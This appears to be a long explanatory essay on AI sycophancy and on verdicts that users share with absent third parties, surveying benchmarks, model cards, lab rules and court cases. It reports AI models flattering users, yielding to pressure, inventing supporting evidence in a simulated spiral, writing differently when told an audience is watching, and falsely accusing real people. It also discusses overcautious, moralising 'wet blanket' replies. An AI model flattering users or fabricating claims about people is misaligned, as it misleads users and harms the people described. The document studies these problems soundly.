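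eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites Rolling Stone's report that users baited Grok with increasingly absurd questions. Many of Grok's answers soon disappeared from X, and Engadget reported that xAI appeared to be deleting them. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to manipulate a model, had led Grok to say "absurdly positive things about me".

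Musk's explanation is at best incomplete. The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the questions were open-ended, and one user had asked who was the greatest person in modern history. But users also looked for questions that would produce ridiculous praise, and the most ridiculous answers spread furthest. Viewers saw a biased sample here too, although this time users were choosing the answers that made the AI look worst.

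This praise flattered Musk instead of the user, so it was not sycophancy in the usual sense. It came a few days after the release of Grok 4.1, which was also more sycophantic towards users than Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that baking soda contains nitrogen. The sycophancy rate was 7 per cent for Grok 4 and 19 or 23 per cent for Grok 4.1, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering. The Decoder noted that the new model also scored highest in a test of emotional intelligence. Nobody has shown that the change in training that made Grok 4.1 more sycophantic towards users also caused the praise of Musk.

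In this case the display motive worked against flattery, because users gained attention by exposing it. But Grok's verdict on Musk and LeBron James is funny even without the rest of the conversation. A wrong answer about baking soda is much less entertaining, so users have less reason to post it.

### What ridicule leaves in place

A 9 for an essay that deserves a 7 is also unlikely to go viral. Suppose people mock only conspicuous flattery, so ridicule begins when the assistant overrates essays by more than 0.3 points, and the company responds by subtracting 70 per cent of the excess over 0.3 from the next version. In the model with a constant of 0.1 and a gain of 0.8, flattery then settles at about 0.34 instead of 0.5. With a gain of 0.5, it still settles at 0.2 because it never becomes conspicuous enough to mock.

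OpenAI's later models are consistent with this pattern. GPT-5 came out more than three months after the rollback, yet it was about as approving as the deliberately flattering chatbot that Cheng and colleagues used.

Newer models also give in to pressure from users. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who push for a particular answer over five messages. In one example, a team lead suspects a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and, without offering new evidence, tells the assistant, "I need you to take my side". The assistant fails if it then calls the delay deliberate.

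Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed between 26.2 and 64.4 per cent of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. An AI judge graded each conversation by looking for the strongest sentence in the user's favour that the user could "paste or act on". About two-thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that repairing or removing one clause would have fixed them. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends.

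These percentages don't show how often models flatter people in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. The kind of failure still matters for displayed outputs, because in 94 per cent of the failures the flattering passage came after the assistant's first reply. A user who shows only that passage hides the pressure that produced it, and viewers see a plausible judgement with nothing obvious to mock.

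### When an audience's approval trains the model

When users rate answers they plan to show to other people, those viewers affect the assistant's training only indirectly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a more direct route, in which an audience's choices train the model. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news articles.

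GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, who compared two posts about the same article and chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained each model to imitate the posts that most characters chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the results for disinformation and other harmful content.

The abstract reports that "a 7.5% engagement boost comes with 188.6% more disinformation". Both figures describe Qwen after the second kind of training. Its posts won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with those of the untrained model, 7.5 points more than an even split. The share of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but remained a small minority. In one example, the post changed the article's death toll for a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

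With Llama, by contrast, posts won 52.4 per cent of comparisons after the same training, while disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Harmful content still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deception reported in the abstract come from different training methods, so they are less closely linked than they appear.

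Human participants judged only Llama's sales pitches, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). Nobody tested whether real social media users preferred the posts that contained more disinformation. El and Zou trained each model on only one round of feedback, so their results show that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, but not that the effect grows from one version to the next.

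### Spirals of belief

A loop can also form within one person's conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. The user in the model starts by giving each of two competing claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, a 50 per cent chance of being true. She then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds.

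In each round she states an opinion, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a result. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

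A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 each time it reports evidence for that claim. One report raises her confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. After 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one, she is over 99 per cent sure of the false claim, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. In their simulations, this almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with an always sycophantic one.

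Making the chatbot report only true evidence reduced the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still report the truth selectively. Warning users about sycophancy also helped. They learned to discount a chatbot that flattered them most of the time, but remained vulnerable to one that did so in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies. A company that cut its chatbot's flattery from most replies to some could therefore leave informed users worse off.

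The chatbot in this model never changes, whereas the training loop changes how sycophantic each new version is. The model also has no viewers, such as a friend whose independent evidence could interrupt a spiral, especially early on. One opposing report as strong as the chatbot's would lower the user's confidence from 60 per cent back to 50, but later only from 99.2 to 98.9.

Friends who know only what her screenshot shows could make the spiral worse. Suppose the chatbot's first report persuades three of them, and she treats each friend's agreement as new evidence as strong as the report. Her confidence then rises to 84 per cent, although the single report behind it justifies only 60 per cent.

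Experimental evidence is more reassuring about ordinary decisions. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to drive people apart. A more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it while still learning from the chatbot's information. But each conversation concerned one small decision, so a self-strengthening loop had little opportunity to develop.

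### How sycophancy has changed in newer models

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. This test covered only first replies, so it would miss most of the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found.

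Sycophancy has risen and fallen across successive models from the same company. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically significant but small, and 3.0 did not differ significantly from 2.0.

At xAI, the change depended on the kind of sycophancy. The table combines the figures for Grok 4.1 with those in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Ranges cover different modes of the same model.

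| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a wrong answer that the user suggests | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Gives substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | not given | 35–38% |

Grok became better at correcting plain mistakes and delusions but still slanted its answers towards what users believed. xAI credits its anti-sycophancy training for the improvement on delusions. The improvement came after the jokes about Musk but may be unrelated to them, since they were about a different kind of flattery.

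The contrast is sharper for a later version. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model abandons a correct answer for a user's wrong one only 0.04 per cent of the time. But it failed 26.2 per cent of the longer conversations in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best result of the eight.

Reducing flattery can also make an assistant colder. Grok 4.6 failed 26.4 per cent of the separate scenarios testing whether a model acknowledged users' feelings and respected their choices, while no other tested model failed more than 5.5 per cent. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent, but its failures on these scenarios rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging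 or moralising. If users dislike this coldness, companies may bring back some of the flattery.

The evidence fits a change in the form of flattery better than a steady rise or fall. Several newer models are better at resisting obvious errors, while flattery persists in slanted answers and in concessions to users who keep pushing. If a loop exists, companies' corrections seem to have kept its gain below 1. But a constant push towards flattery, without a loop, could also produce a flat average, and companies change too much between versions for us to tell from these scores which explanation is right.

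## Should an assistant take into account that others may see its answer?

An answer without flattery can still be unfair to someone who took no part in the conversation. Suppose the student is still angry that her sister left the birthday dinner after an hour. She describes the evening to an assistant and writes, "Tell me whether my sister is a narcissist, I want to send her your answer."

The assistant could answer with only the student in mind, considering her sister's feelings only as far as they matter to the student. It would still have good reason to tell the student that leaving early once is no evidence of narcissism, and that sending a diagnosis would probably make the quarrel worse. But it could also agree, as a close friend might, that her sister sounds selfish and isn't worth planning dinners around.

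Or it could give an answer that would be fair whoever read it, whether or not the student had mentioned sending it. It might tell her that nobody can diagnose a person from one dinner, that it has heard only one account, and that leaving early without an explanation can hurt. The sister might dislike this answer, but she couldn't complain that the assistant had judged her without hearing her side. A fair answer can still take a side. If the student had said that her sister emptied the student's bank account without permission, a fair answer would say that this, if true, was theft.

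A third policy is to adapt the answer when the user says she will show it to someone, or when this seems likely. The assistant would first answer the student's question, then draft a separate message for her sister, such as "I was hurt when you left after an hour. Was something wrong?" The sister could then explain that she had to start work at five the next morning. Adapting can also protect the student, because a message for her sister should leave out whatever the student told the assistant in confidence.

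### Talking about someone who isn't there

In *AI Gossip* (2025), the philosophers Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots can gossip even without motives for it. They define gossip as needing a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. It must also go beyond common knowledge and judge the subject by some norm, usually unfavourably. An assistant that calls a user's sister a narcissist meets all these conditions.

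Their main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who in 2023 published an unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. Friends and readers later sent him screenshots in which other chatbots, asked directly for their opinion of him, criticised him. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis", and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose". Some AI researchers think the newer models learned this hostility from online discussions of the first conversation, which is plausible but unproven.

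Krueger and Osler expect such gossip to make people lose jobs and friendships and feel lasting shame. They don't document any such loss for Roose, but they list false accusations against other people. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT told someone that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexual harassment, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. An invented article is fairly easy to expose, but the sister would find it harder to refute the word "narcissist" because she can't produce a document that proves she isn't one.

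Roose learned what chatbots were writing about him only because people showed him. Similarly, the student's plan to show her sister the verdict is in one way kinder than showing it to her cousin, because her sister can reply. The cousin may believe the verdict for years without mentioning it.

People have always discussed absent relatives with friends, and advice would be impossible if every relative had to be heard first. But the assistant doesn't know the sister as a friend might, so it may miss a false claim about her. Krueger and Osler see the same problem when chatbots pass gossip to each other.

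Under the American Psychiatric Association's "Goldwater rule", members may not offer a professional opinion on a public figure they haven't examined, though they may explain a disorder in general terms. An assistant could likewise tell the student what clinicians mean by narcissism and how it differs from being inconsiderate. This would probably help her more than a yes or no.

### Authority and scale

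If the student called her sister a narcissist, her sister would take it as something said in anger. When an assistant uses the word, it may look like an independent finding, which gives the accusation more authority than one account of one dinner justifies.

Many viewers will probably learn to discount what assistants write about other people's quarrels, but warnings about flattery did little to reduce its influence on people who received it. The assistant is also better placed than the sister to know how little information it had. It can say so in the answer, although the student can crop that sentence out.

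Scale also matters, because an AI company in effect chooses a policy for everyone who sends a similar message, whereas a friend who wrongly calls the sister a narcissist is mistaken about only one family. Suppose a million people ask whether a relative is a narcissist, the assistant agrees in 10 per cent of cases, and 5 per cent of those users forward the answer to the relative. Then 5,000 relatives receive a diagnosis from a machine that has never met them, compared with 1,000 if the assistant agreed in only 2 per cent of cases.

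Excessive caution also has large effects. If 3 per cent of those million people live with someone dangerous, a vague answer fails 30,000 of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, contains arguments from scale both against caution and for it. It warns against avoiding topics in a way that could shut viewpoints out of public life "if repeated at scale". It also tells models not to tailor political persuasion to a user, even if he asks them to change his own mind, because others could then pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

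### What private users could lose

The student decides whether to send the answer, so it seems natural to hold her responsible for what follows. Patients sometimes misquote their doctors to their families, but people don't expect doctors to word every private opinion for relatives who might hear it. OpenAI reasons similarly about shopkeepers who ask how shoplifters operate. A thief could misuse the answer, but OpenAI regards that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior".

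This argument is weaker once the student has announced her plan, because OpenAI already accepts that a stated purpose can change the right answer. Under the same rules, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but refuse if the person wants to build one. A hurtful message does far less harm, so it would justify changing the wording rather than refusing. Krueger and Osler add that the people who design chatbots bear responsibility for what the chatbots produce, though the student is responsible too.

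Users often don't state a purpose, so the assistant has to guess. Suppose 5 per cent of people who ask about a relative intend to show the answer to someone else. If the assistant recognises 80 per cent of them and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the others, about 70 per cent of the people it suspects will have no such plan. Someone who only wanted comfort could then get an answer written for a person who planned to show it to others.

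An assistant can act on a guess without accusing anyone, for instance by mentioning that the sister may have had a reason to leave. That does no harm if the guess is wrong. If the assistant instead adapted only when users stated their plans, those who want ammunition would soon learn to leave out "I want to send her your answer", and the policy would restrain only users who are open about their intentions. An assistant that writes answers that would be fair to any reader does not depend on what users reveal.

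The drawbacks of that policy fall on people who never show their answers to anyone. If users show 2 per cent of answers, wording all of them for possible viewers is worthwhile only if the average benefit when an answer is shown is more than 49 times the average harm when it isn't. One extra sentence about missing facts may well meet that condition, but a page of caveats that buries urgent advice would not. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits and harms.

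If a woman's partner reads her messages and controls her money, an assistant that tries to sound reasonable to him may encourage her to see his side when she needs to hear that his behaviour is controlling. A defender of fairness can reply that a fair answer would tell her this if her account is accurate, because fairness to him doesn't require doubting everything she reports. Considering who else may see the answer could even make it safer for her. If he might read the chat, the assistant should warn her before it discusses how to leave.

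Another worry is that an assistant trained to consider onlookers will think mainly about journalists. OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the general goals behind its rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. The instructions forbid the model to pursue aims of its own, such as revenue for OpenAI. Even so, a company whose chatbot has just been mocked online has a motive to prefer bland answers, and may train for them unintentionally.

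People can partly tell the two kinds of caution apart by reading the answer. An assistant protecting its maker would decline to discuss the sister and recommend a therapist. One trying to be fair to her would still tell the student that leaving without an explanation can hurt, and would ask whether anything had made the evening difficult, which would give both sisters something to respond to.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

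In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back. The February 2025 version also had a default rule called "Don't be sycophantic" that users could override, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blogger's commentary on that version. An override makes sense for someone who wants a pep talk before an interview, but less sense when the user wants to show the praise or verdict to someone else as a sincere opinion.

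OpenAI also asks models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions. In one example, a user complains, "I hate my coworker. He types so slow". The model should sympathise with the user without mocking the colleague, though it may roast a user who asks for it. The ban on gratuitous negativity about individuals is another default, so a user can lift it with an explicit request that breaks no other rule. By default, the model shouldn't insult the student's sister just because the student is angry with her.

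Two passages in OpenAI's guidance for its models concern people who might see or hear an answer. In the first, OpenAI says models should try to avoid errors such as giving inaccurate, damaging information about a person, which social media may amplify. It recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. In the second, a user asks only, "Is the tooth fairy real?" OpenAI prefers an answer that keeps the magic alive, partly because the user could be a parent listening with a child.

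In the tooth fairy example, the model should allow for a child even though the user hasn't mentioned one, so an adult who asks out of curiosity gets a vaguer answer. This does the adult almost no harm, because adults already know the truth. An evasive answer to the narcissism question could harm the student much more, so the tooth fairy example doesn't justify evasion there. But the example does show that OpenAI sometimes wants the model to consider people other than the user.

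OpenAI sometimes goes further when a user wants to aim a message at a particular person. Under its rules, a model should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though it may offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him personally. That rule covers only political persuasion, but a similar approach to family quarrels would let the assistant help the student write to her sister without exploiting her sister's weaknesses.

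OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to these rules on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The change matters for loaded questions such as "Why is my sister such a narcissist?"

OpenAI's models don't always follow its Model Spec. In March 2026, the company reported overall compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how well the models treat absent relatives.

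Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, which Anthropic expected to evolve (Fortune, 2026), the company tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it against their own interests. It also wants Claude to help users without disregarding other people, much as a builder follows a client's wishes but still obeys the safety codes that protect others.

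To deal with scale, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best overall. This exercise is about who might be asking, not who might read the answer. For the student's question, though, considering either group leads to much the same response, because verdicts based on one-sided accounts would often be wrong.

Parts of the constitution also support the opposing case. Anthropic considers it a failure when Claude adds needless caveats, moralises unasked or assumes bad intent on thin evidence. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the legal and reputational harm its behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. Concern about embarrassing screenshots can therefore legitimately affect an answer, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much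 it does.

### When the assistant knows that others are reading

In a group chat, an assistant can tell that other people will see its answer. OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, initially for up to 20 people. If both sisters are in the group, the student can still ask whether her sister is a narcissist, but her sister can add facts the student left out. This gives the assistant a much better basis for an opinion than it would have in a private chat.

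Because both sisters are users, answering for the user alone no longer settles what the assistant should do. OpenAI's rules from October 2025 give a later instruction precedence over an earlier one with the same authority. This works well when one person changes her mind. But if an assistant applied the rule mechanically here, the student could write "Take my side", her sister could reply "No, take mine", and the assistant would side with whoever typed last. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this. The assistant needs some idea of fairness between two users who disagree.

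An assistant that tries to please both people could end up telling them nothing useful. A better answer would separate what they agree on from what they dispute. They agree that the sister left after an hour, but they may disagree about whether she should have explained why. The assistant can give an opinion on that, if they want one, without diagnosing anyone.

A known audience may also call for tact towards the person who asked. If the student was mostly at fault, she might take this better in private than in front of her parents. The assistant can use gentler words in the group, but it would mislead the others if it told the student in private that she was wrong and told the group that nobody was. It should therefore adapt its tone and the personal details it includes more than its judgement.

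Confidentiality is a separate problem. The student may have spent weeks complaining to ChatGPT about her sister, and those chats could affect what it writes in a group chat. When OpenAI launched group chats, it kept personal memories out of them. This protects the student's secrets and keeps her complaints from biasing the assistant against her sister.

The person being discussed may be missing even from a group chat. If the sisters discuss their brother there without him, he has no more chance to reply than he would in a private chat. An assistant in voice mode may also be unable to detect who is listening. Krueger and Osler note that Roose could have been sitting beside someone who asked a chatbot about him, and the chatbot couldn't have checked. They expect assistants to become able to check as they gain access to cameras and microphones, though checking who is in the room raises its own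 privacy problems.

### When a false answer is defamatory

Defamation law covers false statements about absent people. Details vary by country, but the claimant usually has to show that a false statement of fact harmed their reputation and reached someone else. If the student sends the verdict about her sister only to her sister, that message normally isn't defamatory, because no third person receives it. However, the student was herself a third person when she received the assistant's original answer.

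If the student posts a false accusation in a family chat, she publishes it herself, and she generally can't avoid liability by saying that an AI wrote it. Her liability depends largely on the wording. "Narcissist" will often count as an opinion or an insult, but a claim that the sister has a diagnosed disorder, or stole from her employer, is a statement of fact that can be false.

Courts have begun to decide when an AI company is liable. Krueger and Osler mention an American radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement from a non-profit organisation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in that case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the answer would not have taken it as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits. The journalist didn't believe the claim and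 never published it. The court also found that the host had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages.

That reasoning may not apply well to answers that users show to other people. The student sees the warnings around an answer, but her cousin may see only a cropped screenshot, and he can't easily ask ChatGPT what it based the claim on. A company could argue that the student is to blame for removing the warnings. The Georgia decision comes from a trial court and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

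The Hamburg Regional Court in Germany took a stricter view of a public answer in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The two cases differ in more than their audience, since German law makes it easier to stop a false claim without proving damages, and the injunction is only provisional. But a company that lets its chatbot post in public can't count on a court treating the chatbot's answers as a private exchange with one sceptical user.

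Defamation law covers only some of the harm the sister could suffer. A vague or one-sided opinion can damage a family without being a false statement of fact, and few people would sue a sibling over a screenshot. The law therefore gives companies a reason to prevent their assistants from inventing crimes, but much less reason to prevent unfair verdicts about family matters such as a birthday dinner.

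### Where the positions conflict

The three policies lead to similar advice on the student's request. None supports diagnosing her sister from one dinner, because that would mislead the student and be unfair to her sister. A good adviser who cared only about the student would also warn her against sending such a diagnosis. Reducing flattery is consistent with all three policies, so companies can do it without first deciding what they owe to viewers.

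The policies lead to different answers when a response is useful to the user but unfair as a statement to anyone else. Suppose the student asks for the strongest case that her sister owes her an apology. An assistant that answers for her alone can write it, since people have good reasons to rehearse an argument before a difficult conversation. One that tries to be fair to any reader would add that the text argues only one side, or include what her sister might reply. One that adapts would do this only once the student mentioned that she was going to send the text.

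If the student doesn't mention that the answer argues for her side, her sister may mistake it for a considered judgement. A label in the text, such as "the case for your side", would reduce that risk with little inconvenience to the student, though she could delete it.

A label doesn't help when the private answer has to be blunt. A man who asks whether to lend money to his brother again may need to hear that his brother will probably not repay it. That can be an honest estimate from the facts he gave and still do lasting damage if the brother reads it, but softening it would leave the man worse informed about his own money. Researchers could measure how often such answers reach the people they describe, but that wouldn't settle the moral question of how much help a user should give up to protect someone outside the conversation.

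## Which changes would help, and how could they be tested?

An AI company can change how its assistant words an answer, what is attached to the answer when a user shares it, and how users' ratings are used in training. Hardly any studies have tested such changes on answers that users show to other people, so most of the evidence comes from people who asked for advice themselves.

### Changes to the answer

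An assistant can state that it has heard only one side. Users can easily crop out a separate disclaimer, so the assistant could put a condition inside the verdict instead. For example, it could tell a user who complains about a sister, "If she had no reason to leave early, she owes you an apology." A sister who is shown this verdict can also see what she needs to explain. But someone who describes abuse may read such conditions as disbelief.

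The assistant could give its reasons before its score. A language model writes its text in order, so the score can then depend on the reasons. If the score comes first, the reasons may only justify it. Models that reason privately before they answer may already get some of this benefit.

The assistant could also tie each score to a description. A 7 might mean a clear argument that needs better evidence, and a 9 might mean an essay that a student magazine could print unchanged. The student's friends could then compare the description with the essay. Both changes make answers longer. The student could also still ask for a more generous scale, so the description needs to appear beside the number.

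Researchers could easily test these formats by having an assistant score each essay 20 times in each format, sometimes with a note that the user loves the essay. A good format would make the scores vary less and reduce the effect of the note.

### Telling one dispute from both sides

An assistant judging a quarrel should favour the same person whoever tells the story. To test this, researchers can describe a quarrel between a student and her sister as the student would, then as her sister would in a new chat. If the assistant sides with the student in the first chat and her sister in the second, it is favouring whoever asks.

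Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested models on 1,000 pairs of stories based on r/AmITheAsshole. In each pair, one story came from a writer whom the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and the other retold the dispute from the opposing side. The models had to say only whether the writer was in the wrong. Klem and Peters tested them both in the public apps and through the API, the connection that developers and most researchers use. The table shows how often each model found both narrators not in the wrong.

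| Model | Through the API | In the public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both tellers roughly twice as often in the app, where most people get the answers they show to others. Companies add their own instructions in these apps, which may explain the difference, but Klem and Peters could not tell what caused it. They ran the app tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

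They also put each story to the apps three times in separate chats. For 91 per cent of the pairs, all three runs gave the same result on whether the model cleared both tellers. Asking again in the same words may therefore help a user less than the earlier calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed the tries were independent. Longer answers probably vary more than one-word verdicts, though.

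The test measures consistency, not accuracy. A model would pass if it always blamed the writer or always favoured the wrong person. Clearing both people can be correct if neither did anything wrong, but researchers can avoid this problem by making the model choose between them.

TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) illustrates the forced choice. Its presenter, Mikah Sargent, invented a dispute in which Alex cancelled on a friend, Jordan, an hour before Jordan's birthday dinner. He gave GPT-6 the same facts once as Alex and once as Jordan, and it blamed Alex both times. When he then objected twice as Alex, without adding anything about the dinner, GPT-6 softened its verdict to "only slightly". One dispute can't establish how consistent GPT-6 is, but researchers could add the same kind of pushback to larger tests.

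Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran a stricter version with 60 disputes. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Calling a position "my side" made GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, much more likely to favour it. The average shift was large enough to turn a 1 per cent chance into a 99 per cent chance. When told not to be sycophantic, the model overcorrected and tended to favour the other person. Qwen2.5-7B stayed heavily biased towards the user whatever the researchers told it.

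A better remedy was to ask a fresh copy of the model that saw the two people only as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted this blind verdict 79 per cent of the time, slightly more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it didn't (76 per cent). The extra step takes more computing power and time, and the models rarely took it unprompted, so a company would have to build it in. It also can't supply facts that the user left out.

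An assistant could also look consistent because it never changes its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers to factual questions, half of them correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98 per cent of the time, but Opus 5 only 27 per cent. A both-sides test should therefore also add a fact that matters, such as the sister's early shift, and check that the verdict changes.

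### Adding "I will show this to her"

Researchers can test whether assistants already adapt their answers to an audience. They could take a few hundred disputes and add "I will show this to her", "I will keep this to myself", or nothing to the end of each prompt. The private version is necessary because any extra line might change the answer.

Raters who can't see that line would then judge how far each answer favours the user, whether it insults or diagnoses the other person, and whether it mentions what the assistant hasn't heard. If answers favour the user more when she plans to show them, the assistant is giving her material to use against the other person. If they become gentler but still blame the same person, only the tone has changed. Giving the assistant each dispute twice, told once from each side, would also show whether the line makes its verdicts more consistent.

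*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) offers a template for tests that change one detail at a time. It presented the same content either as a third party's or as the user's own, and the model judged it more softly when it was attributed to the user.

The closest test so far of whether the audience matters is another experiment by Shapira and colleagues. They told GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models about equally in both cases, and the researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer. But the questions were factual and the models knew that only accuracy counted, so the result may not hold for verdicts on quarrels, which leave more room to please somebody.

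Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 and found that copies told they had an audience of university researchers wrote longer messages. Telling a model that other people will see its verdict could also lengthen its answer, so raters in a test of verdicts would need to avoid mistaking length for fairness.

### Warning labels

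Companies could also warn people that assistants flatter, and some American legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a June 2026 experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering version of GPT-4o like the one Cheng and colleagues used.

One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner throughout the chat. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how far each banner group differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

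| Outcome | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to use it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
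| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two flattery warnings significantly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but no label significantly changed what they thought of the conflict. The title overstates this contrast, because the warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by almost as much as their belief that the chatbot was objective. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered, and the margins of error for the two warnings rule out a benefit that large in only one of the four comparisons in the last two rows. The warnings may help slightly, but they don't replace the need for a less flattering assistant.

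A label on a shared answer would be read by viewers, whom this experiment didn't study. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change, and that people find it easier to believe that a bias affects others than that it affects them. The student's cousin doesn't feel understood when he sees her screenshot, and he may easily believe that an AI flattered her. But the same warning would appear under a deserved 9 and an undeserved one, so it couldn't help him tell them apart and might only make him distrust both.

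### Context that travels with the answer

Showing how the student got her 9 would help viewers more. When she shares a score, the app could attach the prompt, the number of tries and a link to the full conversation. A line under the score might read "Third try. Earlier scores: 7 and 7." Viewers could then allow for the retries and the prompt's wording.

The app can easily count how often a user regenerates an answer. It would have more trouble recognising a reworded question in a new chat, and it can't count tries on a rival's assistant. The label should therefore give a minimum, such as "at least three tries". Users could still post a screenshot without the history, but if most people include it, viewers might wonder why it is missing.

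The main drawback is that the conversation may contain things the student wrote in confidence about herself or her sister. The app could let her hide passages but mark where she has done so.

To test whether added context helps people judge a shared verdict, researchers could show them the same verdict alone, with its prompt, with the number of tries, or with the whole conversation, and ask how likely the user is to be right. If researchers first measured how often the assistant sides with users who are right and with users who are wrong, they could calculate how far viewers should change their minds. Viewers may overlook a label such as "third try" or not know what to make of it. Researchers should also record whether the added context makes users share fewer answers overall or only fewer flattering ones.

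### Changes to training

A company could ask a small random sample of users why they liked an answer, with options such as "It helped me" and "I want to show it to someone". This would reveal some of the context that reward models lack. Some people will skip the question, and others may not admit that they want to show off, so the company would probably underestimate how often users like an answer because they want to show it to someone.

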